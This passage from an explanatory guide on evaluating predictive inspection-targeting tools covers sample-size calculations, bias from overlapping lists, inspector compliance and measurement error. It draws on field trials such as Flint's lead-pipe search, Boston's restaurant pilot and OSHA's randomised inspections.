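The true difference was 0.282, so splitting the population overstated the model's advantage by 0.9 percentage points, or 3%. Chance would typically move a single trial's result by about seven times as much, and no agency would decide differently because the gain was 29 points instead of 28. For other capacities up to 250, the bias in the model's precision ranged from −11% to 9% of the true value, with an average size of 2%. This bias could matter for a programme with a few dozen visits, or if the hit rate changes sharply near k. Inspecting more places in each half does not generally reduce it.

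Potash advised Chicago's health department to sample from two lists. The bias is a modest reason to do so, and overlap is probably a better one. If the population is split instead, both methods use some of their visits on the kinds of places they agree about, and those visits reveal little about the difference between the methods. Potash's simulation could hardly show this advantage of using two lists, because 100 children drawn at random from 30,000 rarely include any of the model's top 100. In San Jose, by contrast, the two lists of 400 properties had about half their entries in common.

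An agency that is unsure how many inspections it can carry out can make both lists long enough for the largest programme it might run. It can then sample separately from the top, middle and bottom of each list to find where one method starts to outperform the other.

### How many inspections a trial needs

Before the trial, the evaluator should choose the smallest improvement that would be worth having and calculate how many visits it would take to detect it. By convention, trials use a 5% significance level, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, one trial in 20 would wrongly report a difference. They usually also aim for 80% power, so that if the true difference is as large as the evaluator assumed, four trials in five would detect it. For hit rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed is approximately:

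- inspections per list = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Hit rates to tell apart | Inspections per list |
|---|---|
| 18% and 8% | 174 |
| 40% and 28% | 241 |
| 32% and 28% | about 2,060 |
| 11% and 9% | about 3,530 |

The 18% and 8% are the invented city's hit rates for the tool's choices and for routine visits, and the 40% and 28% are its hit rates for the tool's top 200 and for complaints. Small differences take a great many visits to detect, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

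Removing the overlap reduces the number of inspections needed because it widens the gap between the two hit rates. In the example above, the full lists had hit rates of 18% and 8%, but the parts that did not overlap had rates of 20% and 7.5%. Detecting this larger difference takes 116 inspections per list instead of 174.

Even so, the city's 80 visits per list were too few. A trial of that size would miss the difference more than a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its result runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points, or between 3 and 37 extra violations in 200 visits. The city could continue the trial for a second year or accept an uncertain answer. It should not end the trial as soon as the tool is ahead, because a tool that is no better than current practice will often be ahead at some point.

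These numbers are for completed inspections. If inspectors get into 75% of buildings, 174 inspections require 232 attempts. The city also needs more visits if a few landlords own many of the buildings on a list.

### Complaints as one of the lists

An agency can run a trial even though it can't list the year's complaints in advance and may have to respond to every one.

The evaluator can run the comparison in short rounds. At the start of each month, the tool ranks the buildings again to produce one list, and the complaints that arrive during the month form the other. An early visit to a building the tool chose can lead the owner to fix a fault that a tenant would otherwise have reported, which removes a case from the complaint list. Short rounds limit this effect, and they also limit how many buildings on one list join the other during the round. In the rat test by Casey and colleagues,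 a quarter of the blocks the model chose also received a 311 request.

If the agency must answer every complaint, it already knows the results for one of the lists, and only the tool's list needs extra visits. Buildings on both lists get a visit anyway and count towards both hit rates. In the invented city, distinguishing a 40% hit rate from a 28% one takes 241 inspections per list when the two samples are equal in size. With results from all 1,000 complaints, the city needs to inspect only about 147 buildings from the tool's list, which its 200 routine visits can cover.

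If the law allows the agency to leave complaints unanswered, a lottery can decide which ones wait until the end of the round. Reports of blocked exits and other emergencies should stay out of the lottery. Both lists need the same deadline, because slow responses can lower the hit rate for complaints.

*Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) reports a trial that handled complaints in this way. Every morning, FINDER, a tool for detecting outbreaks of food poisoning, gave the health departments of Las Vegas and Chicago a list of suspect restaurants. Inspectors visited them without knowing whether FINDER had prompted the visit. Complaint-based and routine inspections continued as usual, so the researchers could compare all three kinds of inspection over the same months.

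FINDER prompted 61 of 5,038 inspections in Las Vegas between May and August 2016, and 71 of 5,880 in Chicago between November 2016 and March 2017. Chicago made 1,291 complaint-based inspections in the same period. A hit rate of 50% across 71 inspections would have a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 62%. Because the complaint-based group was so much larger, almost all of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the FINDER inspections, and adding more complaint-based inspections would barely have reduced it.

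### Trials in the United States and Senegal

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took part in a trial similar to the one Potash recommends. According to the University of Chicago's E&E Lab, a model for choosing hazardous-waste inspections did better than the agency on past records, but regulators were not convinced. The lab proposed testing the model against the agency in what it calls a "horse race".

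The population was every large producer of hazardous waste that the EPA could inspect in a given year. *Are Inspections Going to Waste?* (Meckel, 2019) describes a trial in which the model and the agency each chose half of the facilities for inspection. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018) reports preliminary hit rates of 40% for the model and 22% for the EPA in finding severe violations. The formula above suggests that about 100 inspections per list are enough to detect a gap that wide.

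*Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports that the model's gain was 46% in a back-test on past records and 79% in the field. The past records covered only about 2% of sites, so nobody could have known in advance whether the back-test overstated the gain, as the one for Washington's rats did, or understated it.

Greenstone also estimated that if the model had chosen all of the roughly 1,190 inspections the EPA made in fiscal year 2017, inspectors would have found 214 additional severe violators. That figure is 1,190 multiplied by the 18-point gap. It assumes that the model's hit rate would stay at 40% however far inspectors went down its list, which is unlikely if the trial tested only the top of the list.

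*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports a trial in Senegal in which tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the rest. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion than the inspectors' did. They were also 17 percentage points less likely to take place, which partly reflects how inspectors treat a list they did not write. Slides from the research programme EDI (2018) give separate counts of the firms chosen by the algorithm, by the inspectors, by both and at random. Keeping these groups separate from the start allows an evaluator to exclude firms that both methods chose, and the random group can provide a base rate.

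### Fire inspections in Washington, D.C.

A tool can predict the outcome it was built to predict and still fail a field trial. The Lab @ DC's *Can predictive models find apartments and businesses at risk of fires?* describes a model that ranked the city's commercial buildings, including apartment buildings with more than four units, by fire risk. The team sorted the buildings into eight tiers, and those in the top three tiers were far more likely to have fires than the rest.

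In a randomised trial, the team gave fire inspectors lists drawn from the roughly 1,500 buildings in the top tier and encouraged them to inspect those on the lists first. The inspectors did not find more fire-code violations than usual.

The team offers two explanations. One is that violations are common in commercial buildings, so inspectors are likely to find some wherever they go. A high base rate limits the possible improvement and makes a small improvement hard to detect. If half of all buildings had violations, distinguishing a 55% violation rate from a 50% one would take about 1,560 inspections in each group. But a high base rate cannot by itself explain why the buildings ranked riskiest were no worse than the usual ones.

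The other explanation is that inspectors might not enter some of the spaces where fires are most likely to start, such as apartment kitchens. Correct fire predictions would then not lead to more recorded violations. Counting fires instead would have required a much larger trial. To detect a fall in the share of buildings with a fire from 2% to 1.5% a year, for example, the city would have needed about 10,800 buildings in each group, several times the size of the top tier.

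In a wider set of buildings, however, inspectors found more violations in the top half of risk scores than in the bottom half. The two results are compatible if violations become more common up to the middle of the ranking and then level off. For example, inspectors might find violations at 40% of buildings in the bottom half and at 60% in both the top half and the top tier. If they already spend most of their time in the top half, a list of top-tier buildings would help them find few extra violations.

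The city responded by simplifying the score, and its dashboard for inspectors now labels each building only "high" (the top half) or "low" (the bottom half). This is sensible, but a trial would give stronger evidence for it. Comparing the two halves shows that the score is related to violations, but not that inspectors will find more violations with the dashboard than without it, because they may already avoid most of the low-risk buildings.

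Sampling from every tier would have shown in advance where violations level off. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) uses such a design for a mental health centre that can offer extra outreach to only some people. The researchers randomly assigned people either to be eligible for the outreach or to receive only the existing service. They then chose people for outreach from several tiers of predicted risk, to test whether the predictions were accurate and which tier benefited most. Outreach does not necessarily help the people at highest risk most, and the same may be true of inspections and buildings.

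The Washington trial also differed slightly from Potash's design, because it measured the effect of giving inspectors a list, whether or not they followed it. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* proposes a similar trial for the EPA's air-pollution inspections, with staged access to the risk scores. This kind of trial is closer to what happens after adoption. But when it finds no gain, the evaluator has to work out whether the list was poor or inspectors ignored it.

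### Food sampling in Hangzhou

Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a more recent field experiment with the food regulator of China's Zhejiang province in October 2024 (*Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions*, 2026). Officials in Hangzhou made two plans for testing food, each with 100 batches. They wrote one plan unaided. For the other, they saw a model's risk score for each type of site, such as restaurants or farmers' markets, and decided themselves how many batches to take from each type. The same team then collected the samples for both plans.

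The AI-guided plan found 11 batches that failed, and the manual plan found 9.

| Type of site | Risk score | Manual plan: batches (failed) | AI-guided plan: batches (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' markets | 0.99 | 37 (7) | 15 (3) |
| Small grocery stores | 0.92 | 4 (0) | 15 (1) |
| Other sites | 0.89 | 2 (0) | 15 (3) |
| Restaurants | 0.61 to 0.86 | 20 (2) | 41 (4) |
| Wholesale markets | 0.18 | 14 (0) | 14 (0) |
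| Fresh food stores | 0.04 | 23 (0) | 0 |
| Supermarkets | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 (9) | 100 (11) |

Wang and colleagues describe this as an improved detection rate, but the difference is two batches. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points in favour of the manual plan to 10 in favour of the AI-guided one. A trial would need about 3,530 batches per plan to reliably detect a true difference of the size observed.

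The experiment is also a weak test of the model itself. The researchers noticed that officials treated the scores as a cut-off, assigning 13 to 15 batches to every type of site with a score above 0.1 and none to the rest. Avoiding fresh food stores was a good decision, since all 23 batches sampled there under the manual plan passed. But officials also assigned 22 fewer batches to farmers' markets than under the manual plan, although these markets had the highest score and a failure rate of 19% (10 of 52) across the two plans. If officials had kept the manual plan and moved only its 37 batches from fresh food stores and wholesale markets to farmers' markets, they might have found about 16 failures. That estimate relies on hindsight, and extra sampling at the same markets might find failures less often. Still, a simple rule based on past failure rates would have been a useful third plan.

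It is also unclear which scores the officials saw. The article's text gives farmers' markets a score of 0.89 and small grocery stores 0.54, while its table of results gives 0.99 and 0.92. Neither plan sampled any supermarkets, so the experiment could not test the model's prediction that they were safe. Because the scores were for types of site, the trial also cannot show whether the model could distinguish a dangerous restaurant from a safe one.

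### Lead pipes in Flint

Many agencies switch to a new method without a trial and compare hit rates before and after. The search for lead pipes in Flint, Michigan, is a well-known example. In 2014 the city changed its water source, and the new water corroded old pipes and carried lead into homes. Officials then had to replace the hazardous service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the main, but had no reliable record of where they were. In this case, a finding is a hazardous pipe, and an inspection usually means digging.

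Researchers at the University of Michigan built a model to predict which homes in Flint had hazardous pipes. The city used it until 2018, when a new contractor, AECOM, stopped using it. The hit rate collapsed, and after a lawsuit the city agreed to use the model again. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) reports that hit rates nearly returned to their earlier level in 2019, and concludes that the model greatly improved the programme.

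The description of the early digs comes from *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018), the 2017 total from *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), which misdates it to 2007, and the 2018 count from WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*.

| Period | How officials chose homes | Homes | Hazardous pipes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Risk factors, no model | 36 | 33 | 92% |
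| Autumn 2016 | Risk factors, no model | 171 | 165 | 96% |
| 2017 | With the model's help | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| 2018, to mid-December | Contractor's own criteria | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |

The highest hit rates came before the model had any influence. Officials chose those early homes because the water had high lead levels or because young children, pregnant women or other vulnerable people lived there. Most were in three neighbourhoods, and Abernethy and colleagues call them "cherry-picked". They also say their model had less effect on which pipes the city replaced than on which homes it inspected more cheaply, using a truck that exposes the pipe with a water jet and a vacuum. The researchers chose some of the inspected homes to be representative of the city, so the 70% may understate how well the model could target. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2019) that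 the early rate was 80% to 82% among homes the city visited intending to replace the pipe.

Much changed in 2018 besides the use of a model. Water Online (2019) reports that AECOM considered which homes had active water accounts, along with maps and old records, and that the mayor ordered it to check every house on the blocks it selected. The order was also meant to address complaints from residents that crews had replaced their neighbours' pipes and left theirs in the ground. Checking every house on a street to reassure residents means digging up many safe pipes, which lowers the hit rate even if the city chooses the streets well.

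The areas where crews dug changed too. In the five voting precincts where crews dug most in 2018, they made 1,565 excavations and found lead in about 8%. The model, trained on earlier data, had predicted about 19%. In the five precincts with the highest predictions, crews dug only 74 times and found lead almost every time.

Choosing areas is part of choosing homes, so a change of area does not by itself make the comparison unfair. But politics, fairness and the contractor's criteria all influenced the choice of areas, and the hit rates cannot be used to separate their effects from the effect of no longer using the model. A simple rule, such as starting with the oldest neighbourhoods, might also have avoided the worst precincts, since a home's age, value and location were among the model's most informative inputs.

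The precinct figures are better evidence for the model than the yearly totals because they compare places in the same year, under the same contractor, with predictions made beforehand. They also make it unlikely that the hit rate fell because earlier crews had already removed most of the lead. The recovery in 2019 also supports the model, since a steady trend would not produce a fall followed by a rise. But the 74 digs were not a random sample of the high-risk precincts, and none of this evidence measures how much better the model was than a simple rule.

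A small trial in early 2018 could have shown whether the model chose homes better than AECOM did, before the contractor dug up thousands of safe pipes. The city could have taken one list of homes from the model and one from AECOM, removed any homes on both, and drawn addresses at random from each. If the true hit rates were near 70% and 15%, 20 digs from each list would almost certainly have shown the difference.

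## Checking how inspectors use the list and record what they find

A ranking can identify worse places than inspectors would have chosen and still not help an agency, because inspectors may not visit them. An evaluator therefore has to check separately whether the places on the list are worse and whether inspectors find more problems once they have it. Both results depend on which places inspectors skipped and how closely they inspected the others.

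### Counting every inspector who received the list

Suppose the invented city assigns inspectors to two groups by lottery and gives each group 100 of its 200 routine visits. One group receives a list of 100 buildings from the tool, and the other works as usual. As in the earlier trial, 18% of the tool's buildings have a serious violation, and the usual choices have a hit rate of 8%. But the inspectors with the list visit only 30 of its buildings, mostly ones that look neglected from the street, and find 9 violations. They choose the other 70 buildings themselves and find 6 more.

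| What the evaluator compares | With the tool's list | Usual practice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits by each group | 15 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 7 points |
| Completed visits to listed buildings | 9 of 30 (30%) | 8 of 100 | 22 points |
| The whole list, if inspectors had visited all of it | 18 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 10 points |

Researchers call a comparison of all visits by assigned list an "intention to treat" analysis. It counts everyone who received the list, whether or not they followed it. Handing out the list gained the city 7 more findings per 100 visits. The comparison is fair because the lottery decided who received the list.

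Comparing only completed visits reintroduces selection bias into a randomised trial. Inspectors chose those 30 buildings partly by appearance, which the tool's data do not include, so the 22 points reflect the inspectors' judgement as well as the ranking. Selection can also bias the result in the opposite direction.

The 10-point difference measures the ranking itself, but the city could not calculate it from these visits because inspectors did not visit 70 of the listed buildings. The list's hit rate could be anywhere from 9% to 79%. A short list that inspectors finish is therefore more informative than a long one they choose from.

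When a small department assigns lists by inspector, one strict inspector can raise a whole group's hit rate. The agency can reduce this problem by having every inspector work with the list in some weeks and without it in others, choosing the weeks by lottery.

### Boston's restaurant inspectors in 2016

A pilot in Boston shows how hard it can be to separate the quality of a list from the way inspectors use it. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues published an account of the pilot in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2024). The city is not named there, but it is in an earlier version, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues' *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019).

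The pilot ran from 1 February to 25 March 2016, in four periods of about two weeks. Before each period, the head inspector asked inspectors to rank the restaurants in their area in the order they intended to visit them. The city made two more rankings of the same restaurants. One ranked them by the average number of violations at their past inspections. The other used a machine-learning model, trained on past violations and Yelp data, that had come second in the 2015 tournament. The city chose this model over the winner because its own staff could run it more easily.

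The city's data team took equal numbers of restaurants from the top of each ranking, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into a single list for each inspector. The list did not show which method had picked each restaurant. The pilot left out restaurants with complaints, repeat inspections and high-risk places such as hospitals, so it cannot show whether either algorithm would do better than choosing inspections based on complaints.

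Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, about 20 per inspector. A later draft of the article, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, focuses on 674 restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20. The outcome is the tournament's points score, which assigns 5 points to each of the most serious violations.

| Method that ranked the restaurant in its top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Share visited | Average points when visited |
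|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple rule only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Model only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants that only an algorithm chose averaged about 5 points more than those that only inspectors chose, roughly the value of one serious violation. The simple rule did nearly as well as the model. But with fewer than 30 visits to each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about 4 points in favour of the rule to 4 in favour of the model. The pilot therefore gives a city no reason to pay for the model, although it does not show that the two are equally good.

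The size of the gain depends on how the analyst counts restaurants that appear on several lists. The figures in the table imply an advantage of more than 70% for the algorithms because they exclude restaurants that inspectors and an algorithm both chose. The 2019 version counted each restaurant under every method that picked it, which gave an average of 8.2 points for the inspectors' choices and about 50% more for the algorithms'. The 50% figure is closer to what the city would gain by replacing one whole list with another.

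### Did the algorithms choose worse restaurants?

All of these averages come from completed visits. Inspectors skipped more than 70% of the restaurants that only an algorithm had chosen, and they may have skipped the clean ones. The researchers checked whether inspectors had visited mainly the algorithms' highest-ranked choices and found little sign of it. However, the rankings used only the information the algorithms had, so this check could not detect whether inspectors skipped restaurants because of something they saw on the spot, such as through a window.

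A more useful test is to calculate how clean the skipped restaurants would have to be to cancel the algorithms' advantage. Suppose the restaurants that only inspectors chose average 6.8 points, whether or not anyone visited them. The model's 108 choices would have the same average only if the 79 that inspectors skipped averaged about 5 points, less than half the 11.8 points at the 29 they visited. The figure for the simple rule is almost the same. Inspectors would have had to be very good at telling which restaurants were worse to produce a gap that large, so the algorithms probably did choose worse restaurants than inspectors did, though the difference may be less than 5 points.

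Hiding the labels gave limited protection against bias, because inspectors had just written their own rankings and could recognise their own choices. The city had also told them that the added restaurants were chosen using data meant to identify those more likely to have violations. An inspector who expects to find problems may search harder, which would raise the scores of the algorithms' choices.

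### Did inspectors make better choices with the list?

Kim and colleagues conclude that better predictions did not lead to better decisions, because inspectors were about half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own. The pilot could not directly measure the new lists' effect on decisions, because no inspectors worked without them during those eight weeks.

The figures in the draft nevertheless suggest a partial gain. They imply that visited restaurants in the inspectors' own top 20, including those an algorithm also chose, averaged about 7.9 points, compared with about 9.2 for all 280 visits. If inspectors had followed the shuffled lists in order, they would have visited the same share of each group, and the average would have been about 10.3. So inspectors may have obtained around half of the gain available from the mixed lists. This calculation assumes that skipped restaurants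 resemble visited ones, and that without the lists inspectors would have visited restaurants like those they visited from their own rankings.

Inspectors most often said they departed from the list because it ignored distance. This was a reasonable complaint, since a shuffled list makes a poor route, but distance does not explain all their choices. An unvisited restaurant picked by an algorithm was often closer than the one they went to next. The restaurants they chose themselves also did not have significantly more overdue inspections, more serious violations or more customers. Inspectors did favour older businesses. Their choices had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 years for the model's choices and 3.2 years for the simple rule's.

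The published article is slightly less critical of the inspectors than the draft. It reports that they overrode recommendations partly to serve other goals of the department, though without improving results overall. It also expands the interviews with other inspection departments from 29 to 55, and all of those departments gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose. In one department described in the draft, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used the algorithm's recommendations. An agency like that would learn little about the ranking by comparing its hit rate before and after buying a tool.

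### Discretion that helps

Overriding an algorithm can also be the right decision. In the Senegal trial, the cases chosen by tax inspectors revealed more evasion than those chosen by the algorithm, and a recent study in Peru found that managers were better than an algorithm at deciding who should do which work.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied an algorithm that assigned cases to legal analysts at the environmental enforcement agency OEFA. These analysts handle cases after inspectors have reported a suspected breach, so the algorithm was not used to choose whom to inspect. In 2023, a lottery determined whether each analyst received cases from the algorithm or from their managers. The algorithm first drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists for the managers' group and asked managers to share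 out those cases themselves, so both groups worked on similar cases.

By the end of the year, analysts had completed 44% of the cases managers assigned and 38% of those the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, the researchers estimated that using the algorithm lowered the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The evidence for this effect is borderline. A test that reshuffled the lottery 1,000 times gave a p-value of 0.07, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the method of assignment had no effect.

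Analysing cases by their original assignment can correct for cases that switch groups, but it can't recover results from lists that nobody worked on. In this study, the agency moved about 3% of the cases from the managers' group to the algorithm's after the lottery. The estimated effect was 5.0 points with those cases counted in their original group and 5.6 with them counted in the group they ended up in. But the agency also cancelled some analysts' lists, reducing the managers' group from 46 lists to 39 and the algorithm's from 58 to 56. If the cancelled lists would have gone to slower analysts, the comparison favours the managers. The remaining groups were similar in age, experience and type of case, which makes a large bias less likely.

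The managers' advantage seems to come from knowing their staff. When managers assigned cases, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to have a complex case, compared with 3 points when the algorithm assigned them and tried to equalise workloads. Most of the algorithm's shortfall was in complex cases, although this result is also borderline. Managers may have done unusually well because the experiment left them with fewer analysts to consider.

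An inspection agency could apply this by using a tool to choose the buildings and having supervisors assign the inspectors. That may be a good way to run a programme, but it would spoil a trial if supervisors sent their best inspectors to the buildings the tool selected.

Inspectors can still have some freedom to depart from the list. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* recommends building "documented exceptions" into health inspections. If inspectors write down a reason for every address they skip, the agency can test their judgement by sending someone else to inspect a random sample of those addresses. If the sampled places have few violations, the inspectors were right to skip them.

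### What a recorded hit rate measures

Even when inspectors visit every address, they may miss violations or record some that are not there. The hit rate in the records depends on both kinds of error:

- observed hit rate = true rate × (1 − missed share) + (1 − true rate) × false share

The "true rate" is the share of inspected places that have a problem. The "missed share" is the share of inspected places with a problem where the inspector fails to record it. The "false share" is the share of inspected places without a problem where the inspector records one.

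Suppose 40% of the places on a tool's list have a serious violation, compared with 20% of the places on the inspectors' own list. Inspectors wrongly record a violation at 5% of places without one. They miss 25% of the places with a violation when they do a full inspection and 60% when they check only the outside.

| List and type of inspection | True rate | Missed share | Observed hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
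| Tool's list, full inspection | 40% | 25% | 33% |
| Inspectors' list, full inspection | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| Tool's list, outside only | 40% | 60% | 19% |

When both lists get a full inspection, the errors shrink the difference from 20 points to 14 but leave the tool ahead. By the formula in the previous section, detecting the smaller difference would take about 150 inspections per list instead of 79. When the places the tool chose get only an outside check, the two lists look equally good, even though those places are twice as likely to have a violation. More visits would not correct this error, because it comes from inspecting the two lists differently.

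Inspectors can disagree often, even when they see the same conditions. Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016) describes an experiment in which a health department's food inspectors worked side by side in pairs and disagreed 60% of the time. This suggests that an evaluator should measure disagreement before treating a difference of a few points between lists as real. The figure does not mean that inspectors are wrong about 60% of serious violations, since a restaurant inspection covers many items and two people can differ over a minor one.

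### Inspections later in the day

The timing of a visit can also affect what inspectors record. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and another 5.07% fewer when the visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. A separate analysis indicated that these declines were not simply due to inspectors leaving the cleaner places until later.

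These effects are small, but they add up over a day. An inspector's fourth visit would produce about 9% fewer citations than the first, or about 14% fewer if it might also run late. If inspectors visited the tool's restaurants each morning and their own choices each afternoon, the tool would seem better even if both groups of restaurants were equally clean.

Each additional violation at one establishment also increased the number an inspector cited at the next by about 1.5%. This could make an effective ranking look better than it is, because inspectors working down a list of high-risk places would keep coming from places with many violations. If each place on the tool's list had five more violations than a typical place, inspectors would cite about 8% more at the next one. Shuffling the two lists together prevents most of this bias, because inspectors are then equally likely to come from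 a place with many violations whichever list the next place is on.

The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, measures fatigue by the time already spent inspecting that day instead of by the number of visits. It estimates that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if the schedule effects disappeared and the effects of the previous inspection doubled. According to Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, these changes would raise the average from 2.42 violations per inspection to 2.69.

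The researchers treat the extra citations as real violations that inspectors now miss. They assume the false share in the formula is zero because inspectors need evidence to cite anything, and the inspectors they interviewed agreed. The assumption seems safer for fatigue than for the effect of a previous visit. An inspector who has just left a filthy kitchen might notice more at the next one, but might also judge a doubtful case too harshly.

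### Washington's housing inspections from the street

For the Washington housing-code test, The Lab @ DC built a model from census data, tax records, building permits and past violations. The hit rate was 24% for the model's 260 properties and 50% for random inspections. This result is impossible to interpret because the two groups were inspected differently, with inspectors seeing the model's properties only from outside.

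Chance cannot explain the gap, as the 95% confidence interval for the 24% runs from about 19% to 29%. But the random inspections presumably went indoors, where many housing violations are. If inspectors never recorded false violations, the true rate among the model's choices would be:

- true rate = 24% ÷ (1 − missed share)

If an outside check misses half of the properties with violations, the true violation rate is 48%, about the same as for random inspections. If it misses 70%, the true rate is 80% and the model was very good, but if it misses 20%, the true rate is 30% and the model was worse than random selection. The test can't show which of these is right, because nobody inspected the same properties both inside and out.

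The 50% may also differ from the base rate. Before the project, an employee picked the "random" properties by hand from a spreadsheet of thousands, and people who choose this way can favour familiar names or streets without meaning to. The project replaced this with an automated draw, which the department kept after it stopped using the model.

The Lab @ DC also suggests that a change in how staff entered data could have contributed. If inspectors began recording violations differently after the period covered by the training data, the model would have learned to predict violations as they were recorded before the change.

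For a better comparison, the same inspectors could, with little extra work, have checked the outsides of another 260 properties drawn at random. If they had found violations at 10% of them, the model's choices would have had 2.4 times the hit rate of a random draw. This result would still have shown only that the model could predict visible faults, so the city would also have needed to send inspectors inside some properties from each group.

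A later D.C. Council act requires proactive inspections of apartment buildings to cover the exterior, all common interior areas and individual units. This makes hit rates easier to compare, but inspectors can still miss problems indoors. Legal Aid DC, which represents tenants, has testified that some properties received certificates of compliance after proactive inspections despite obvious and serious violations.

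### Safeguards during the trial

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct afterwards. Besides hiding the source of each address, using one checklist and giving every inspector both lists, as in the earlier trial design, the agency can take five precautions:

- If inspectors wrote one of the lists, have them swap areas for the trial so that nobody inspects their own choices.
- Have inspectors mark each checklist item as safe, unsafe or not checked. A blank could mean either that there was no problem or that nobody looked.
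- Inspect to the same depth. If some visits can only cover the outside, compare them with outside checks from the other list, and record how much of each building the inspector saw.
- Spread each list across the inspector's day, so that neither gets most of the late visits. To keep travel short, the agency can group addresses by neighbourhood before shuffling them.
- Have a second inspector check a random sample of places from each list, without seeing the first inspector's notes.

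The agency should also keep a row for every address on either list, including those nobody visited. Each row should record the date of any attempt, whether the inspector got in, what they found and any reason for skipping the address. An evaluator who has only the completed inspections cannot compare the lists as the agency assigned them.

The second inspections give an estimate of how often inspectors miss serious violations. Suppose two inspectors separately check 50 buildings on the same day. The first records serious violations at 20, and the second records them at 15 of those 20. If the first inspector's findings are all real, the second missed serious violations at 5 of the 20 buildings, or 25%. With only 20 buildings in the calculation, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 44%. The estimate will be too low if both inspectors tend to miss the same things, such as a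 fault behind a locked door.

When comparing two lists, it matters more that inspectors miss the same share of violations on both than exactly what that share is. If the second inspector confirms 75% of findings on the tool's list and 74% on the other, missed violations probably make the tool's advantage look smaller than it is. If the figures are 90% and 60%, inspectors may be searching the tool's buildings more carefully, and the evaluator should find out why before attributing the difference to the ranking.

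## Deciding whether the gain justifies adopting the tool

A tool that passes a field trial finds more violations than current practice with the same number of inspections. But agencies inspect to prevent fires, injuries and illness, and finding more violations does not always reduce harm. The tool also costs money, and the visits it prompts may delay other inspections.

### Findings and harm

A hit rate counts every finding equally. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) gives a tax example. If an agency audits ten people with incomes above $10 million, nine audits may find nothing while the tenth recovers $500,000. Managers who wanted a high hit rate would audit poorer people instead, because their errors are easier to prove.

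Some problems would have ended without a visit, because the owner was about to make a repair or a tenant was about to complain. Finding such a problem a week early prevents only a week of danger. What matters is the difference an inspection makes:

- harm prevented by a visit = harm expected without the visit − harm expected after it

Workplaces with high injury rates may have few violations. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has long used injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that this sends inspectors to many firms that have high injury rates but fully comply with the rules. This method also misses firms that under-report injuries or whose hazards haven't yet hurt anyone badly.

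Inspections may also deter violations at places that inspectors never visit. A hit rate does not measure this benefit, and deterrence can lower the hit rate because owners who expect a visit may make repairs beforehand.

### Choosing workplaces by the effect of an inspection

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran the Site-Specific Targeting programme. Each year it listed the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates two years earlier, and about 7,000 more with the next-highest rates. When a local office could not visit every workplace on a list, software randomly selected which ones to inspect.

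Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to measure what an inspection achieves. They compared 6,977 entries that the software drew from the 2001–2010 lists with 9,164 that it did not draw. For each entry, they counted serious injuries, those causing days away from work, over five years. Employers report injuries whether or not an inspector comes, so the study largely avoids the problem of selective labels.

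Being drawn for inspection reduced a workplace's serious injuries by about 3.5%. But inspectors never reached some of the workplaces that the software drew, and within the next few years they visited 28% of those it didn't draw. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. They estimate that a serious injury costs society $53,529, which makes an inspection worth about $125,000, or 35 times what OSHA spends on it.

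Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the research, gives a more cautious estimate. In the researchers' pre-planned analysis, which covered four years, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries (p = 0.07). The foundation calls this estimate conservative because it does not adjust for later inspections in the comparison group. Preventing even 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000, more than 12 times the $3,400 cost of an inspection, although neither figure includes what employers spend on repairs.

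The researchers then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had inspected the same number of workplaces but chosen them from its lists in other ways. One model predicted how many injuries each workplace would have without an inspection. Another used the lottery to estimate how much an inspection would reduce injuries at each workplace. They trained both models on half of the randomised sample, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits.

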